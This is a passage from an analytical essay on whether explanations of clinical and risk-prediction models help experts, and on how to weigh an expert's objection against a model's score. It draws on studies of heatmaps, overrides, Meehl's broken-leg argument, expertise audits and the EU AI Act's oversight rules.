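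Explanations can also be designed to conceal a model's faults. In an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, 41 participants judged whether to trust a model that made wrong decisions. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that participants were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model with a misleading explanation as with none, although its decisions were the same in both conditions.

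Bauer and colleagues suggest why people might trust a prediction because its explanation matches their beliefs. Following a prediction whose explanation contradicts your beliefs means admitting that you may have been wrong, which is unpleasant, while a supportive explanation is flattering. They didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that people have no other way to check most predictions. A doctor can't verify today that a patient will have a heart attack next year, so she judges the reasons given for the prediction.

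### Heatmaps that helped

The best evidence for explanations comes from tasks where people can check what an explanation points to. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, and 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All of them saw a model's score from 0 to 100, and a random half also saw a heatmap. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty cases that people catch and the share of sound cases that they pass.

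| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Factory workers and radiologists both became more accurate, but only the factory workers overruled more of the model's mistakes. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled slightly fewer mistakes, and their whole gain came from following correct predictions more often.

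The models also made few mistakes to overrule, since their published accuracy implies that each was wrong about only five images. With heatmaps, the average worker therefore corrected about half a mistake more and followed about ten more correct predictions. The average radiologist followed about four more correct predictions. The heatmaps mainly stopped people from overriding correct predictions, which is valuable because workers without them were less accurate than the model would have been alone (88.6% against 95.6%).

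This differs from the usual argument that experts use domain knowledge to catch a model's bad reasoning. A heatmap on a circuit board shows a worker where to look, so he can see whether a component is missing. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained people recruited online, who gained 6.3 points, almost as much as the workers' 7.7, so domain knowledge was evidently not essential. A bar attributing 38% of a risk score to C-reactive protein gives a cardiologist nothing comparable to inspect.

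Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier study in which explanations added only 1.5 points. This is apparently the Jabbour trial, where the gain from the ordinary model was 4.4 points with heatmaps and 2.9 without. They suggest that the study's biased predictions could have made participants trust the AI less. If so, heatmaps are less useful when the model is sometimes badly wrong, which is when a hospital most needs them.

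Other favourable results are smaller or less relevant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations, but the gain from adding explanations was not significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit, but all the advice in that study was correct, so an explanation that made people trust the model blindly would also have looked helpful.

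The type of explanation and the clinician's experience also matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Prinster and colleagues in which explaining the features in the individual image improved radiologists' accuracy more than comparing it to typical examples. It also cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. This second finding weakens the idea that explanations let experts apply their expertise.

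### Experiments since 2025

Recent experiments have tested a wider range of explanations, including text written by language models, with results that are still mixed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), one of the more favourable studies, adding written explanations to an AI system's advice raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% without measurably reducing how often people overrode wrong advice. The estimate was barely statistically significant (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.00 to 1.33), and accuracy rose by only 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points.

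*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found no such gain. Participants answered first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%, still far below the AI's accuracy of about 76%. The explanation didn't raise accuracy further, but average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. Experts who become more confident without becoming more accurate may be harder to correct later.

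*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) shows the trap clearly. Advice from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some of the model's answers included a citation, which is a different kind of reason from a feature importance but could be just as reassuring. The table covers cases where the physician and the model initially disagreed.

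| | Advice without a citation | Advice with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right and resisted wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

Physicians trusted both good and bad advice more when it came with citations. Part of the difference could come from the questions, since the model may have cited sources more often for certain kinds of case. But if citations had helped physicians tell right answers from wrong ones, the second row should not have fallen so far.

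Expertise may give some protection against wrong AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, in which laypeople who saw explanations from a language model deferred to it too readily, while experienced physicians better resisted wrong advice. It also notes that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but has not necessarily helped them tell good advice from bad.

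Some experts may not read feature importances at all, in which case the importances can't help them decide when to override. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026) showed explanations of recommended settings for an ore-crushing machine to two process engineers and a specialist in such machines. All three skipped the breakdown by feature and went straight to the recommendation. This is thin evidence, since it comes from three people's informal comments.

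One alternative is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared 125 clinicians who saw inaccurate predictions about patients with acute respiratory failure to 134 who saw no prediction because the system withheld it. Withholding the inaccurate predictions recovered part of the accuracy lost to them, but clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

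### When the better model disagrees

Even if explanations helped experts catch every model error, experts would still have to accept correct predictions they disagree with. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that this is a central obstacle to using good clinical models. A model can outperform a physician only by contradicting her in some cases where she is wrong, and physicians don't know how to use information that conflicts with their beliefs.

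Suppose a doctor makes the right yes-or-no diagnosis for 80 of 100 patients, a model does so for 90, and their errors are independent. These figures are also invented.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 |

The doctor and the model disagree about 26 patients. If the doctor uses the model only when it agrees with her, she still gets 80 right. If she always follows it, she gets 90 right. If she could tell who was right in each disagreement, she would get 98 right. She improves on the model only if more than half of her overrides are correct, but she is right in only 8 of the 26 disagreements, or 31%. She therefore needs a sign of which disagreements she is likely to be right about.

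An implausible explanation is weak evidence that the model is wrong. A model that weighted the features as the doctor does would usually have reached her diagnosis, so when the model disagrees with her, its explanation will often look wrong to her too. This would happen in many of the 18 cases where the model is right, as well as in the 8 where it is wrong. Explanations are therefore most convincing when the model agrees with the doctor, which is when she has least to learn from it.

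Knowing a fact that the model lacks is a much better sign that the doctor should override the score than seeing a chart that conflicts with her beliefs. If she knows about a dental abscess that isn't in the data, she has a reason to reject the score whether or not the chart matches her beliefs. The chart may still help by showing that C-reactive protein, which an abscess can raise, affected the score enough for the abscess to change it.

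Marwaha and colleagues conclude that accurate recommendations are not enough and that algorithms must also change physicians' minds when the physicians are wrong. They suggest structured protocols for how physicians and algorithms interact. A simple example would be asking for the doctor's own diagnosis first. In the third apartment experiment, people gave their own price estimates before seeing the model's prediction, and the researchers measured how far they then moved towards it. Someone who first says $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved a quarter of the way. On average, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model moved no further than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature one. Transparency didn't make them more willing to accept a prediction they disagreed with, even though the model was usually more accurate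 than they were.

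## How much weight should an expert's objection get?

When an expert disagrees with a model, her belief and the data can both count, each in proportion to how reliable it is. The calculation is different for a feature's effect than for one person's score. An objection to a ranking must first be restated as a claim about effects or predictions.

### Weighing a belief against an estimate

In an invented example, a specialist believes that a feature raises the risk of an outcome, but in the model it lowers the risk. She expects an effect of +0.5 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds by 1.65. Her uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.25, so she sees only about a 2% chance that the true effect is negative. The data give an estimate of −0.3 (standard error 0.1), which multiplies the odds by 0.74.

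The standard method weights each figure by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty. The specialist's belief has a precision of 1/0.25² = 16, and the estimate has a precision of 1/0.1² = 100. The combined effect is

$$\frac{16 \times 0.5 + 100 \times (-0.3)}{16 + 100} = -0.19$$

The specialist gets 14% of the weight, and the feature still appears protective. But the standard error covers only random variation in which patients were sampled. An unrecorded confounder could also have shifted the estimate, as extra treatment did for asthmatic patients with pneumonia. If the possible shift has a standard deviation of 0.6, the estimate's precision falls to 1/(0.1² + 0.6²) = 2.7, and the combined effect becomes +0.38.

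| | Weight on the specialist's belief | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| No confounding | 14% | −0.19 |
| No confounding, 100 times as many patients | 0.2% | −0.30 |
| Possible confounding | 86% | +0.38 |
| Possible confounding, 100 times as many patients | 85% | +0.38 |

With 100 times as many patients, the standard error falls to 0.01, so the specialist's belief hardly matters unless there is confounding. If there is, the extra patients change almost nothing, because the same confounder affects them too. The combined effect changes sign when the standard deviation of the confounding is about 0.17, so the two sides should be arguing about how large the confounding could be.

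The figure of 0.6 is itself a judgement, and a stubborn expert could win any dispute by choosing a large enough value. A value of 0.6 means that confounding could easily change the odds ratio by a factor of 1.8, so anyone who proposes it should be able to name a confounder that could have an effect that large.

The calculation assumes that both uncertainties follow a normal distribution and that confounding is equally likely to push the estimate up or down. If the specialist knows the direction of the confounding, she should correct the estimate first. Suppose extra treatment makes the feature look safer by about 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The corrected estimate is +0.3, and the combined effect is +0.42.

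The specialist's belief must also be independent of the data. If she formed it by treating the same hospital's patients, the calculation counts those patients twice. Her stated uncertainty must be accurate too. If her standard deviation should have been 0.5, the combined effect, allowing for possible confounding, falls from +0.38 to +0.18.

The size of the disagreement is a useful check on these assumptions. The belief and the estimate are 0.8 apart. Without confounding, the gap should have a standard deviation of √(0.25² + 0.1²) = 0.27, so a gap this large would occur about three times in 1,000. The result of −0.19 therefore combines two figures that probably can't both be right. Either confounding or overconfidence on the specialist's part would explain the gap.

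Allowing for confounding matters when a hospital will use the predictions to decide who gets treated, as in the asthma case, but not when it only wants to forecast deaths under its current treatment.

### Broken legs

In his 1954 book, Meehl imagined a formula that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the professor has just broken his leg, nobody sensible would trust the formula. It doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data.

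Meehl was answering critics who thought statistics could not apply to individuals. One of them, the psychologist Gordon Allport, argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so. Meehl's broken-leg argument allows for a fact about one person to outweigh a statistic, but someone has to identify the fact and know how it affects the outcome. The uniqueness of every person is not a reason to raise or lower anyone's estimated risk.

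In 1989, Meehl, Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong changes than right ones.

A real broken leg is easy to verify, and its effect is obvious and nearly decisive. To lower the professor's chance from 90% to 1%, it would have to be about 900 times as common on evenings when he stays at home as on evenings when he goes out. The facts that practitioners cite are usually much weaker. The strength a fact needs follows from Bayes' rule:

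$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{share with the fact among cases with the outcome}}{\text{share with the fact among cases without it}}$$

Suppose an agency acts when the risk reaches 30%, and the score puts a man's risk at 10%. His odds are 1/9, and a 30% risk is odds of 3/7. For a fact the expert cites to raise his risk to 30%, it must be about (3/7)/(1/9) = 3.9 times as common among people with his score who have the outcome as among those who don't. Out of 1,000 people with his score, 100 will have the outcome. If the fact is true of 39 of those 100 and of 90 of the other 900, then 39 of the 129 people with the fact have the outcome, which is about 30%.

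| Risk according to the score | How many times as common the fact must be to reach 30% |
|---|---|
| 3% | 13.9 |
| 10% | 3.9 |
| 20% | 1.7 |
| 25% | 1.3 |

The ratio has to hold among people with the same score. Missed appointments might be four times as common among people who are later rearrested as among those who aren't, but mostly because people who miss appointments also have long criminal records. If missed appointments are only 1.5 times as common when the two groups have the same score, they raise a 10% risk to just 14%.

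By this standard, federal probation officers needed very strong evidence to move people from low to high risk. Low scorers had a 4% chance of arrest within a year and high scorers had a 32% chance, so the officers were in effect claiming to know something about 11 times as common among people who would be rearrested as among those who wouldn't. The actual ratio was about 1. Among chest-pain patients with low HEART scores, doctors chose to admit those who went on to have an event 5.4 times as often as those who didn't, although admission itself probably led to some of the stents that counted as events.

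An expert who spots every real exception can still override too often. Suppose 1,000 people have a 10% risk, and ten of them have a decisive fact that makes the outcome certain. An officer finds all ten but also wrongly treats 90 others, whose risk is only 9%, as exceptions. About 18 of the 100 people she overrides will have the outcome, which is still well below the 30% line. The group would have reached that line only if she had made no more than about 33 mistaken exceptions.

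### Testing whether experts know something extra

The broken-leg argument depends on the expert having information that the score lacks. Comparing their accuracy can't show whether the expert has it, because an expert may know something important that isn't in the data but use the recorded features so badly that the score still predicts better.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test that avoids this problem. They look for pairs of cases that have identical recorded features but that the expert treated differently. No model restricted to those features can tell the two cases apart. If the expert's judgements still follow the outcomes, she must be using something else. Formally, the test's null hypothesis is

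$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

which means that once the features *X* are known, the expert's judgement *Ŷ* provides no further information about the outcome *Y*.

The test pairs cases with the same features, or the closest available. A computer flips a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the expert's two judgements, then counts how many errors she would have made over all pairs. It repeats this 1,000 times. If the expert has no extra information, her real judgements should be no better than the swapped ones. If her real judgements almost always produce fewer errors, chance is an unlikely explanation.

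Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine features, such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted patients as needing admission if they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients met this definition.

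| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients needing admission who got it | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors could distinguish between some patients whom the score could not, even though these figures might lead a hospital to conclude that it should follow the score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in only two. When doctors admitted one patient in a pair and sent the other home, and only one needed admission, they had almost always admitted the right one. Coin flips would produce a split this lopsided less than once in a billion attempts.

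The other 956 pairs provided no information, because the doctors had treated both patients alike or the patients had the same outcome. The doctors admitted nearly everyone, so their decisions rarely showed which patient they considered safer. The result is strong evidence that the doctors know something extra, but it doesn't show how much this knowledge would improve decisions. A negative result from few pairs would also have been hard to interpret. With only 100 pairs, the split was five to one, which is not statistically significant.

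As with the stents in the HEART study, admission may have created part of the difference, because an urgent procedure in hospital counts as evidence that the patient needed admission. Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure, and that the records include patients who came back. These points reduce the problem but don't remove it.

The test also compares doctors only with models that use the same recorded features. The score doesn't include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. If doctors' extra information is mainly facts like this, the hospital could record them and build a better score. Some of the extra information may also come from exact laboratory values, which the score groups into bands, although Alur and colleagues found similar results when they defined the features in other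 ways.

A hospital also needs to know for which patients the doctors' judgement helps. In a follow-up paper, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) found that 2,893 of the patients fell into 669 groups whose members had identical features. Most groups contained only a handful of people, too few to test separately. The researchers therefore formed larger groups, within which no model of a chosen type could predict the outcome much better than by giving every patient the group's average. For small decision trees, they needed only seven groups. Within each group, they used the doctors' decisions to predict the outcome.

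Suppose one such group has 100 patients, of whom 40 need admission (these figures are invented). The model gives everyone a 40% risk. The doctors would admit 50 patients, including 30 of the 40 who need it. The combined prediction is 60% for patients the doctors would admit and 20% for the rest, which reduces the average squared error from 0.24 to 0.20. Alur and colleagues prove that, apart from a small approximation error, the reduction is at least four times the squared covariance between the doctors' decisions and the outcomes. The covariance here is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, so the minimum reduction is 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, which matches the reduction in this example.

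If the doctors' decisions in a group of patients are unrelated to the outcomes, the covariance is zero and the method ignores those decisions. The method therefore uses outcomes to set the weight of the doctors' opinion separately for each kind of patient.

### Combining predictions instead of overriding

Averaging the expert's opinion with the model's prediction gives the opinion some weight, rather than all of it as an override does. This limits the error when experts are right about the direction of a change but exaggerate its size, as the federal probation officers did.

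Averaging the expert's prediction with the model's can help even if the expert is less accurate. Suppose the model's predictions are typically off by 10 percentage points and the expert's by 15. If their errors are uncorrelated, a simple average is off by about 9 points, and weighting each prediction by its precision reduces this to 8.3. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the simple average is off by 10.9 points, which is worse than the model alone. The best weighting then gives the expert 14% and reduces the error to 9.8 points. Once the correlation exceeds 10/15, or 0.67, giving the expert any positive weight makes the prediction worse.

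The argument for averaging is therefore strongest when the expert and the model make different mistakes, for example because they have different information. It fails when the expert knows a decisive fact that the model lacks, such as the professor's broken leg. If the formula gives him a 90% chance of going to the cinema and his doctor gives him none, averaging produces 45%, when the forecast should follow the doctor.

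A study of transplant patients is a well-known attempt to combine clinicians' judgement with a model's predictions without averaging the two. In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues used records of 1,537 kidney, liver and heart transplants to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. "Centaur" is a chess term for a team of a human and a computer. The researchers also collected 125 risk estimates from 38 clinicians, who saw the same patient records that the model used.

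The clinicians' AUC was 0.55, barely better than guessing, while the model's was 0.89 on the same patients. The clinicians most often based their estimates on facts such as a history of diabetes and average blood sugar, while the model relied more on unusually high and low readings during the hospital stay. After seeing the model's prediction, the clinicians moved on average 36% of the way towards it, and their AUC rose to 0.61. Given how much more accurate the model was, they should have moved nearly all the way. Transplant specialists moved 54% of the way and reached an AUC of 0.88, while endocrinologists moved 26% and reached 0.52, but these figures come from only 47 and 78 estimates respectively.

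Orfanoudaki and colleagues built the centaur by first fitting a linear formula to the clinicians' estimates, much like the models of judges Dawes described. They then gave the machine-learning model the formula's estimate for each patient as an extra feature. The AUC rose from 0.840 to 0.864.

The extra feature can't add information about a patient, because the formula calculates it from features the model already had. The gain more likely came about because a model built from decision trees has difficulty learning a simple weighted sum from about 1,150 training patients, and the clinicians' formula supplied one. A useful control would be to add a linear formula fitted to the patients' outcomes. If that raised the AUC by as much, the clinicians' intuition would not be the cause. The gain of 0.024 is also uncertain, because each test set contained only about 88 readmitted patients.

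The clinicians never met these patients, so they had no chance to notice a decisive fact that the model lacked. Orfanoudaki and colleagues mention a more relevant 2019 study, in which Arnold and colleagues collected doctors' predictions about hospital patients they were treating. The doctors and an early-warning model predicted deterioration about equally well, and there was evidence that combining the two could do better than either alone.

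### From objection to audit

European law will soon require many organisations to let people override their models. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output in any situation, and stop it. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). The Annex III date was originally 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

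Article 14 guarantees the power to override but doesn't set a standard for when an override is justified. An organisation can develop one by treating each objection as a claim to test, such as an emergency doctor's view that the Glasgow-Blatchford score underestimates the risk for patients on blood thinners.

1. **Record the objection before the outcome is known.** The doctor writes down the direction and size of the effect she expects, with a range. She might say that blood thinners triple the odds of needing admission among patients with the same score, and that the true factor is probably between 1.5 and 6. This gives the precision calculation the numbers it needs and prevents hindsight from improving her record.

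2. **Name the mechanism.** Blood thinners make it harder for bleeding to stop, and the score leaves them out. Other objections might involve a faulty measurement or a treatment that hides a danger, and each needs a different check. If the doctor can say only that the score feels too low, her objection should get no more weight than her past record with such feelings justifies.

3. **Check the data.** The hospital compares patients with the same score who do and don't take blood thinners. The score already includes heart failure, and many patients with heart failure take blood thinners, so part of the effect may already be in the score. The hospital should also check whether doctors admit these patients more readily, since that would affect the recorded outcomes.

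4. **Test the correction externally.** The developers add blood thinners to the score using one hospital's data, then compare the old and new versions at another hospital, preferably one with different admission habits. If the new version predicts better there, the correction is unlikely to reflect a quirk of the first hospital.

5. **Audit the overrides.** Until the score changes, staff can override it, but they should save the original score, their reason and the eventual outcome. The hospital then compares overridden patients with others who had the same score. If either decision would be acceptable for a borderline patient, it can carry out a random half of the proposed overrides. Comparing the two halves shows what the overrides achieved, and the half that staff did not carry out shows whether the doctors had identified riskier patients.

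An audit can detect large differences quickly. If patients with a 10% score have a 30% risk when doctors override it, 50 overrides should produce about 15 outcomes instead of five. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes far more cases. Even after 900 overrides, a two-point difference is only about twice its standard error. Few individuals override that often, which is one reason courts would struggle to identify the minority of judges who override well.

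Auditing overrides by reason is more practical, because a hospital can pool every case in which any doctor cited blood thinners. If those overrides keep proving right, blood thinners belong in the score. Otherwise, the hospital should stop accepting them as a reason to override the score.
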